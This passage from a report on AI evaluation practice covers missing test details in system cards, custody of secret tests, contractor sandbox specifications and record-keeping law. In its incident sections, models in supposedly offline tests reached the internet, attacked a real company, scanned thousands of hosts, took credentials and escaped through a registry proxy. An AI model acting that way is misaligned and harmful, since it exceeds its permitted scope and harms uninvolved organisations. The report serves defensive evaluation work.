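*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much broader assessment, suggests that missing details are normal in AI testing. Its public tool gathers existing reports into one format, derived from a review of 52 papers and from interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

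Each result in the tool has a path that runs from a family of benchmarks down to a single metric. For example, the path for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH shows that this was the accuracy on the advanced questions of a version called MATH-500. For results like this, the tool flags missing settings such as temperature, the output limit and the prompt template.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them. When both a developer and an outside party had reported a result, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the reproducibility fields and the developers had filled in none.

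These figures need some caution because most of the benchmarks measure general abilities rather than dangerous ones, and because the tool relies on other databases. A field may be empty because the collecting software lost a detail that the developer had published. Reuel and colleagues found differences above their 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups where several organisations had reported the same metric. However, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, and the few with results from several may not be typical.

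The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the tool, asks developers to disclose the harness and its version, the test set, the number of attempts, and any limits on reasoning and output. An advantage of this list over STREAM's checklist for re-running tests is that it explicitly includes the harness version. STREAM is stronger on what a result means for the risk of misuse. A developer could meet both with little extra work, since a harness such as Inspect already records most of the settings in its run log.

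### Why details are missing, and what could replace them

Reed and colleagues could only guess why developers had left out so much. One likely reason is that some details might help an attacker. For instance, a question about a particular virus could draw attention to it, and a prompt that gets dangerous answers from a model could work for anyone. The usual remedy is to redact the hazardous part, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. Reed and colleagues recommend hiding details such as the pathogen's name. A redacted question still shows what kind of reasoning a test requires, but it may hide how difficult the question is.

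Publishing one private question carries little risk, although developers may also fear that such questions will end up in training data. In Anthropic's set of 33, a model that memorised one question could raise its score by at most three percentage points, and the company could exclude that question from later results.

Commercial secrecy matters most for elicitation, since a good scaffold or prompting method can also improve a company's products. STREAM recommends giving sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and including that party's statement in the card. For elicitation, the statement could confirm that the developer followed good practice. The statement helps readers decide whether to trust a score, but it doesn't explain how to reproduce the score. To make that possible, the outside party would have to keep the details and have permission to use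 or share them later.

The simplest reason for leaving out details about test setups is lack of time. Several in-house teams and outside testers may contribute to one card under a tight deadline. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. It received the updated configurations on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. STREAM offers a three-page template to speed up the writing. A developer could also publish a card on time and add details about the tests in the following weeks, as companies already do with corrections.

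The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends sorting information about biology tests into three tiers:

| Tier | Who may see it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The research question, general methods, models tested, one redacted example question per benchmark, main results and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers | Complete threat scenarios, detailed methods, the main techniques for improving a model's performance |
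| Private | The developer and others who need the information to manage the risk | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private test sets |

The Forum and STREAM agree that developers should publish an example question, so neither considers this too dangerous in general. They differ on elicitation. Many experts in the Forum's discussions wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but they didn't reach enough agreement to put these methods in the public tier. The Forum suggests that a developer could instead disclose how many hours it spent on elicitation or whether it gave the model tools. These details would indicate how hard the developer tried, but they wouldn't be enough for anyone to repeat the test.

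Under the Forum's approach, the right tier can also depend on the result. Some experts argue that a developer should be more open when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the details are less hazardous and outsiders need them to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is reasonable for security, but it leaves the public record least detailed for the most dangerous models, which later teams will most want for comparison. Readers may also start to take an unusually brief account as a sign that a model is dangerous.

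Details that are kept secret now could be published later. The Forum suggests that information about a specific weakness could be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The same approach would suit test set-ups, because a prompt that is hazardous today may be harmless once the model has been retired. Publishing it then would help people compare old results with new ones.

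### Withheld, omitted or never recorded

Publishing details later works only if somebody wrote them down. A gap in a system card looks the same to readers whatever its cause, but a later team's chances of filling it vary a lot:

| Cause of the gap | Example | Where a later team could find the detail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withheld it | The text of a prompt that draws out hazardous answers | With the developer or an outside party that checked it |
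| The developer had it but didn't include it | The number of runs | In the run log, while the log exists |
| Another document contains it | Human experts' scores | In the benchmark's own paper |
| Nobody recorded it | Why the team rejected four other prompts | Only with someone who remembers |

The EvalEval Coalition takes an empty field to mean that the developer has made no claim. This is a fair rule for a public database because it avoids guessing. But someone who takes over the testing needs to know whether the missing detail is worth asking for, and developers could indicate this by labelling each gap.

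The entry below does this for the invented cyber test from the start of this report, in which a model succeeded in 133 of 380 attempts. In this example, the engineer tried five prompts and kept the best one.

```
Task:         network break-in, version 1-A
Items:        38 of 40; two machines were broken
Model:        release candidate, checkpoint rc-2
Safeguards:   classifiers off, safety training kept
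Elicitation:  best of five prompts
              winning prompt: withheld (hazard),
                  copy held by an outside institute
              other four prompts: not recorded
Token limit:  2.5 million; reason not recorded
Runs:         10 attempts per item, 133 successes
Scorer:       exact match with the flag
Network:      planned offline; not tested
```

An entry like this would take a few lines of a system card and contain nothing that would help an attacker. A successor can see from it that the 35% came from a tuned prompt, that the institute may be able to supply the winning prompt, and that asking for the other four would waste time.

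The last line records the plan separately from what somebody tested, because Anthropic's supposedly offline cyber tests turned out to be online. Developers should also record the two separately for other settings that affect safety or the score, such as the access Zero Energy's models had at the start.

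## Who keeps the records when tests are secret or contracted out

A system card's statement that an outside institute holds a prompt is useful to a later team only if the institute still has the prompt and is allowed to share it. The same is true of the other parts of a secret test. One organisation may have the questions, another the virtual machines and a third the run logs, and a later team may need all of them.

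### A public harness for secret tests

Inspect is public, but the tests people run on it can be private. It loads each task as separate code, so a biosecurity team can keep the task in a private repository with its questions, answers and container images. The team can still publish which release of Inspect it used, the task version and the commit. Someone who later gets permission to see the test will know which copy to ask for and which software to run it on.

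Running a private task can reveal parts of it to other companies. If a supplier tests a model through the developer's servers, the developer receives every question and could save it. The developer doesn't receive the marking criteria, because the supplier runs the scorer on its own computers. But if the scorer uses another company's language model as a grader, that company receives the criteria and the answers. The supplier can avoid this by running a grader on its own hardware. To keep the questions from the developer as well, the supplier would need a copy of the tested model's files, which few developers would want to hand over before a release.

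### Three places to keep a test

Suppose a supplier writes 60 virology questions and a developer pays to have its new model tested on them. The two companies could agree on any of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who could repeat the test if the supplier left | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer holds the questions, code, answers and logs | The developer | A licence that ends with the contract; nobody who knows how to mark borderline answers |
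| The supplier keeps the test and returns scores | Whoever gets the supplier's files, if anyone does | The developer has no marking criteria and no scorer |
| A third party holds a sealed copy | The third party, or a new supplier that it admits | No access to the model; files that no longer run |

The first arrangement makes re-runs easiest, because the developer can test every new checkpoint without asking anyone. It also gives outsiders the least assurance, because the developer could drop a test that gives awkward results or let the questions slip into training data, and nobody else would have a copy to check against.

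A supplier that keeps its own test can give several companies' models the same questions and retest older models in a better format, as SecureBio did with o1 and o3. However, if the supplier closes, the developer may be left with only a single percentage score. The developer can reduce this loss by asking in advance for the score on each numbered question, the task version and a checksum of the test files. The scores allow re-analysis, and the checksum would show whether files found later match the originals.

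To make a sealed copy, the supplier encrypts the complete test and deposits it with a custodian, an organisation that has no other use for it. The contract lists the events that allow the custodian to open it, such as the supplier's closure or a dispute over a result. Somebody should run the copy at deposit and perhaps once a year afterwards, since a sealed archive can lack a password or a container image without anyone noticing. The supplier's own staff could do this on the custodian's machines, so nobody new sees the questions.

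A government institute is an obvious custodian of the records, but it also needs access to the model it wants to test. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Such an institute could have every file from an old test and still have to wait for the public version of the model, with its safeguards on, to rerun it.

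Evaluators can also have access to records without having custody of them. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR is in the third. Its staff work on Anthropic's hardware, so they could lose the records when their agreement ends unless it lets them keep copies.

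### Suppliers that change hands

Two of the four suppliers that Reed and colleagues found behind the biology tests now have new owners. Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific's business in 2024, and NDTV describes Faculty as Accenture's AI business. A supplier's name in a system card doesn't show whether its questions and graders moved to the buyer. A developer that wants to repeat one of Gryphon's tests would have to ask Deloitte for the files and permission to use them, and would need new graders if the original ones have left.

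SecureBio remains a non-profit. Its work for Anthropic shows how little a supplier can see. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and has the lowest tier of access. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

Confidentiality terms can prevent a supplier from handing over its test records even if the files survive. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A supplier under such terms might have complete logs but no right to show them to its successor. The simplest remedy is a clause, agreed before the first run, that names who may receive the records if the contract ends or the supplier is sold.

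### Two companies, two versions of "offline"

In the tests behind Anthropic's hacking incidents, Claude was told in its prompts that it was offline, but the machines of Anthropic's contractor, Irregular, were online. Anthropic blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, also spoke of a misunderstanding, but in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he says the isolation guards "were not set up as they were intended" and cites human error and time pressure.

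These accounts are compatible, but they don't show whether Irregular departed from an agreed design or the two companies understood the agreement differently. Lahav has disclosed few technical details, according to Bloomberg. If both companies had signed one description of the environment, each could have compared the machines with it before the first run, and an investigator could now tell which explanation is right.

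The problem also affected other clients. OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular had let OpenAI's models reach the public internet during tests meant to be isolated. Meta and Google later disclosed their own incidents, with Google the last of the four companies to do so. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular says all four companies' incidents were one issue and that it told the companies in late July.

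Each client's knowledge of the incidents depended partly on who had looked at the records. Anthropic found its incidents in transcripts it had kept, and then notified Irregular. Meta said it had learned of its incident from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether any clients beyond the three then known were affected, Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. A client without its own transcripts would have had to rely on Irregular to tell it privately. Irregular had only about 35 employees, so if one or two engineers had left, much of what anyone knew about an old configuration could also have been lost.

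### One written specification

An environment specification is a short document from which both companies work. This one is invented:

```
Specification:   network B, version 3
Routes out:      the model's API, nothing else
Check:           before each batch, every machine tries
                 three outside addresses; expect no reply
Last check:      4 June, 09:10; machine 7 got a reply;
                 batch cancelled
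Targets:         machines 1 to 9
Target name:     kestrel-foods.example
Prompt:          "Do not access the internet. Attack
                 only machines 1 to 9."
Known solution:  worked on 3 June
Logs:            one copy each; keep for five years
If contract      contractor delivers images, task code
ends:            and marking notes within 30 days
Changes:         both companies sign
```

The second line replaces the word "offline", which is ambiguous because even an isolated test usually needs a connection to the model's API, the interface through which the harness sends requests. Some tests also allow a connection to a software registry. Any permitted connection can give a model a way to escape. The models that broke into Hugging Face escaped through a flaw in a registry proxy, a server that relays requests to a software registry.

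The target's name needs care. In one of the Claude incidents, Irregular's fictional company had the same name as a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found and attacked the real one. A name ending in ".example" would avoid such a match, because internet standards reserve those names and no real site can have one.

The known solution matters for a similar reason. Anthropic says that in another incident, the internal research model couldn't reach its intended target and scanned roughly 9,000 others. Testing the solution that morning might have shown that the target was unreachable.

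Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox that can reach only the model's API, unless the test needs the internet. Someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- The partner has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.
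- The partner confirms that each challenge has a solution.
- Every prompt states the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries.
- A monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Anthropic also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a configuration error leaves the connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

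These requirements would probably have prevented the incidents, since the first alone would have revealed the open connection. Anthropic follows them internally and has resumed outside cyber tests under them. Semafor reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

However, the published practices don't say how long a partner must keep its logs or what it must hand over when it stops work. They make future tests safer but don't make old ones easier to repeat. The last lines of the invented specification cover both points with little extra work, since the two companies are already negotiating.

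### Finding the affected runs later

A specification shows what the companies agreed, but a client may learn months later that the environment was faulty. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes three contract terms that would let the client find out whether the fault affected its own runs.

The supplier would give the client a dated record of each run, with the version of the environment, the network policy in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, and an identifier for the stored evidence. It would notify the client of any serious defect in an environment the client's runs had used, even if the defect was found in someone else's test. On request, it would check whether the client's past runs used the faulty configuration and report the result.

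The second term is the most useful addition to ordinary contracts, which tend to require notice only if something goes wrong in the client's own test. A supplier that found an open connection during one developer's test might therefore have no duty to warn the next. The third term is of little use unless the supplier has kept the run records. According to the commentary, logs otherwise expire, and the people who ran a test may work in a different team from those who maintain the harness. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed the January incident, so a supplier with several clients could easily miss one too.

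Large developers can probably get such information without a special clause, because suppliers depend on their business. The clause matters more to a small developer or a government department that has bought a single test.

### What the law requires

New York came close to legally requiring detailed test records. Print A of the bill behind its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on the New York State Senate's website, would have required large developers to record the tests they used to assess a frontier model, and the results, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

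The clause applied only "as and when reasonably possible" and gave outside testers no right to see the records, although print A also required an annual audit by an independent party with access to unredacted material. The clause concerned only the procedure, so a developer wouldn't have had to keep a retired model available. But it would have covered much of what system cards leave out, including prompts and limits.

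In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, which was based on a later print, B. She objected at the time that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes became law in March 2026. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the act's main article with a new one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains no duty to keep replicable test records.

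| | Print A of the original bill | Law from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer must keep | Details of tests and results that let others replicate the procedure | Information it has redacted from documents the law makes it publish |
| How long | Deployment plus five years | Five years |
| Maximum penalties under the act | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

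Large developers must still publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The five-year rule covers only information that a developer redacts from such a document. A developer that published a two-sentence summary of a cyber test and redacted nothing could delete the run log the next day without breaking that rule, because the log was never part of the document.

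The new article could restore some of the lost duty in two ways, if developers or the state's new AI office choose to act. A large developer faces a penalty if it fails to follow its own published safety framework, so a promise in that framework to keep logs for ten years would be enforceable. The office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements.

California's SB 53 is no obvious substitute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws have identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports. Unlike New York's amended act, California's law protects whistleblowers. That protection could matter when an employee's memory is the only evidence of a faulty test, but it doesn't require anyone to record the fault in writing.

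### The archives of chemical laboratories

Laboratories that test chemicals for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have much stricter duties. The agency's good laboratory practice rules, 40 CFR Part 792, are set out in eCFR's *Reporting of study results*. They apply to chemical studies and not to AI, but several of them address problems that evaluation teams also have:

| Rule for a chemical study | Equivalent for an AI test |
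|---|---|
| A named person is responsible for the archive | One person who can find any run log |
| An index allows quick retrieval | A list of runs by model, task version and environment |
| Only authorised people may enter | Access controls on test questions and hazardous answers |
| The laboratory keeps raw data and letters about how to interpret them | Transcripts, plus the messages in which staff decided to drop two challenges |
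| The final report gives the place where the data are stored | A system card that names the holder of the logs |
| Corrections need a reason, a date and a signature | Score edits in which the field for a reason is compulsory |

The rule about letters is the most valuable one to copy, because the reasons missing from run logs are often in emails or chat messages, which a company may delete on a different schedule from the logs.

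How long a laboratory must keep its records and samples depends on why it did the study. If the EPA ordered the study through a test rule, the minimum is ten years from the date the rule takes effect. If the study was done under a negotiated agreement, it is ten years from the agreement's published acceptance. For some other submissions, it is five years after the agency receives the results. Laboratories need to keep fragile samples only while they are still good enough to evaluate. Similarly, the records of a test on a model hosted on a company's servers can outlast any chance of repeating the test on that model.

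If a laboratory or a commercial archive goes out of business, its records must go to the archives of the study's sponsor, and the EPA must receive written notice. An equivalent rule for AI tests would prevent the worst outcome, the loss of all records when a supplier closes. But the sponsor would be the developer, which would then receive questions that the supplier had kept from it, and the test would lose its independence. It would be better for those questions to go to a third party, though the developer could receive the logs of its own models. The existing rule also covers only closure, so it wouldn't have applied when Gryphon and Faculty changed owners. An AI version would need to cover sales and expired contracts as well.

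### The cost of keeping dangerous transcripts

An archive of misuse tests is a tempting target for theft because it can contain the best answers that models gave to dangerous questions with their safeguards off, working attack code, and the prompts that produced both. A thief could use this material without access to the models. Every extra copy, including one in a custodian's safe, adds to the risk.

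Transcripts can also contain other people's secrets. Anthropic says that in the four Claude Opus 4.7 runs that affected a real company, the model extracted passwords or similar credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In July, Anthropic withheld all but one of the transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

Deleting everything early would have been worse, even for those organisations, because the transcripts showed what the models had taken. The dates also give a rough idea of how long logs need to be kept. Staff found the January incident in August, so a rule to delete transcripts after six months would have destroyed the evidence before they found it. A one-year minimum would have preserved the transcripts of all four incidents, but it might still be too short for a team that wants to compare models across several years.

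Removing sensitive details is a reasonable compromise, but it can make a later search fail. If a privacy filter had deleted the network and web addresses from Anthropic's old transcripts, the company's wide search would have found nothing. A better filter would replace each address with a consistent label, such as "public address 17", and store the key separately. Investigators could then see that a model had contacted an outside system, and could identify that system if they had to warn its owner.

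Different parts of a record also carry different risks:

| Record | Main danger | A reasonable way to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, versions and scores by question number | Low | Indefinitely, with several copies |
| Cyber transcripts | Live passwords, personal data, unpatched vulnerabilities | Encrypted; labels in place of personal data; review once owners have fixed their systems |
| Biology and chemistry transcripts | Hazardous instructions | Encrypted and offline; two people needed to open them |
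| Questions, answers and marking criteria | Leaks into training data; hazardous details | One working copy and one sealed copy |

Cyber transcripts often become less dangerous as owners change passwords and repair software, but a correct answer about making a pathogen more harmful stays dangerous. For biology, a team might therefore keep every score and setting but destroy the most hazardous passages once a second specialist has checked the scoring. The team couldn't re-score those answers later, which is a real loss if the scorer proves faulty, but destroying the passages may be the right choice for a small number of answers.
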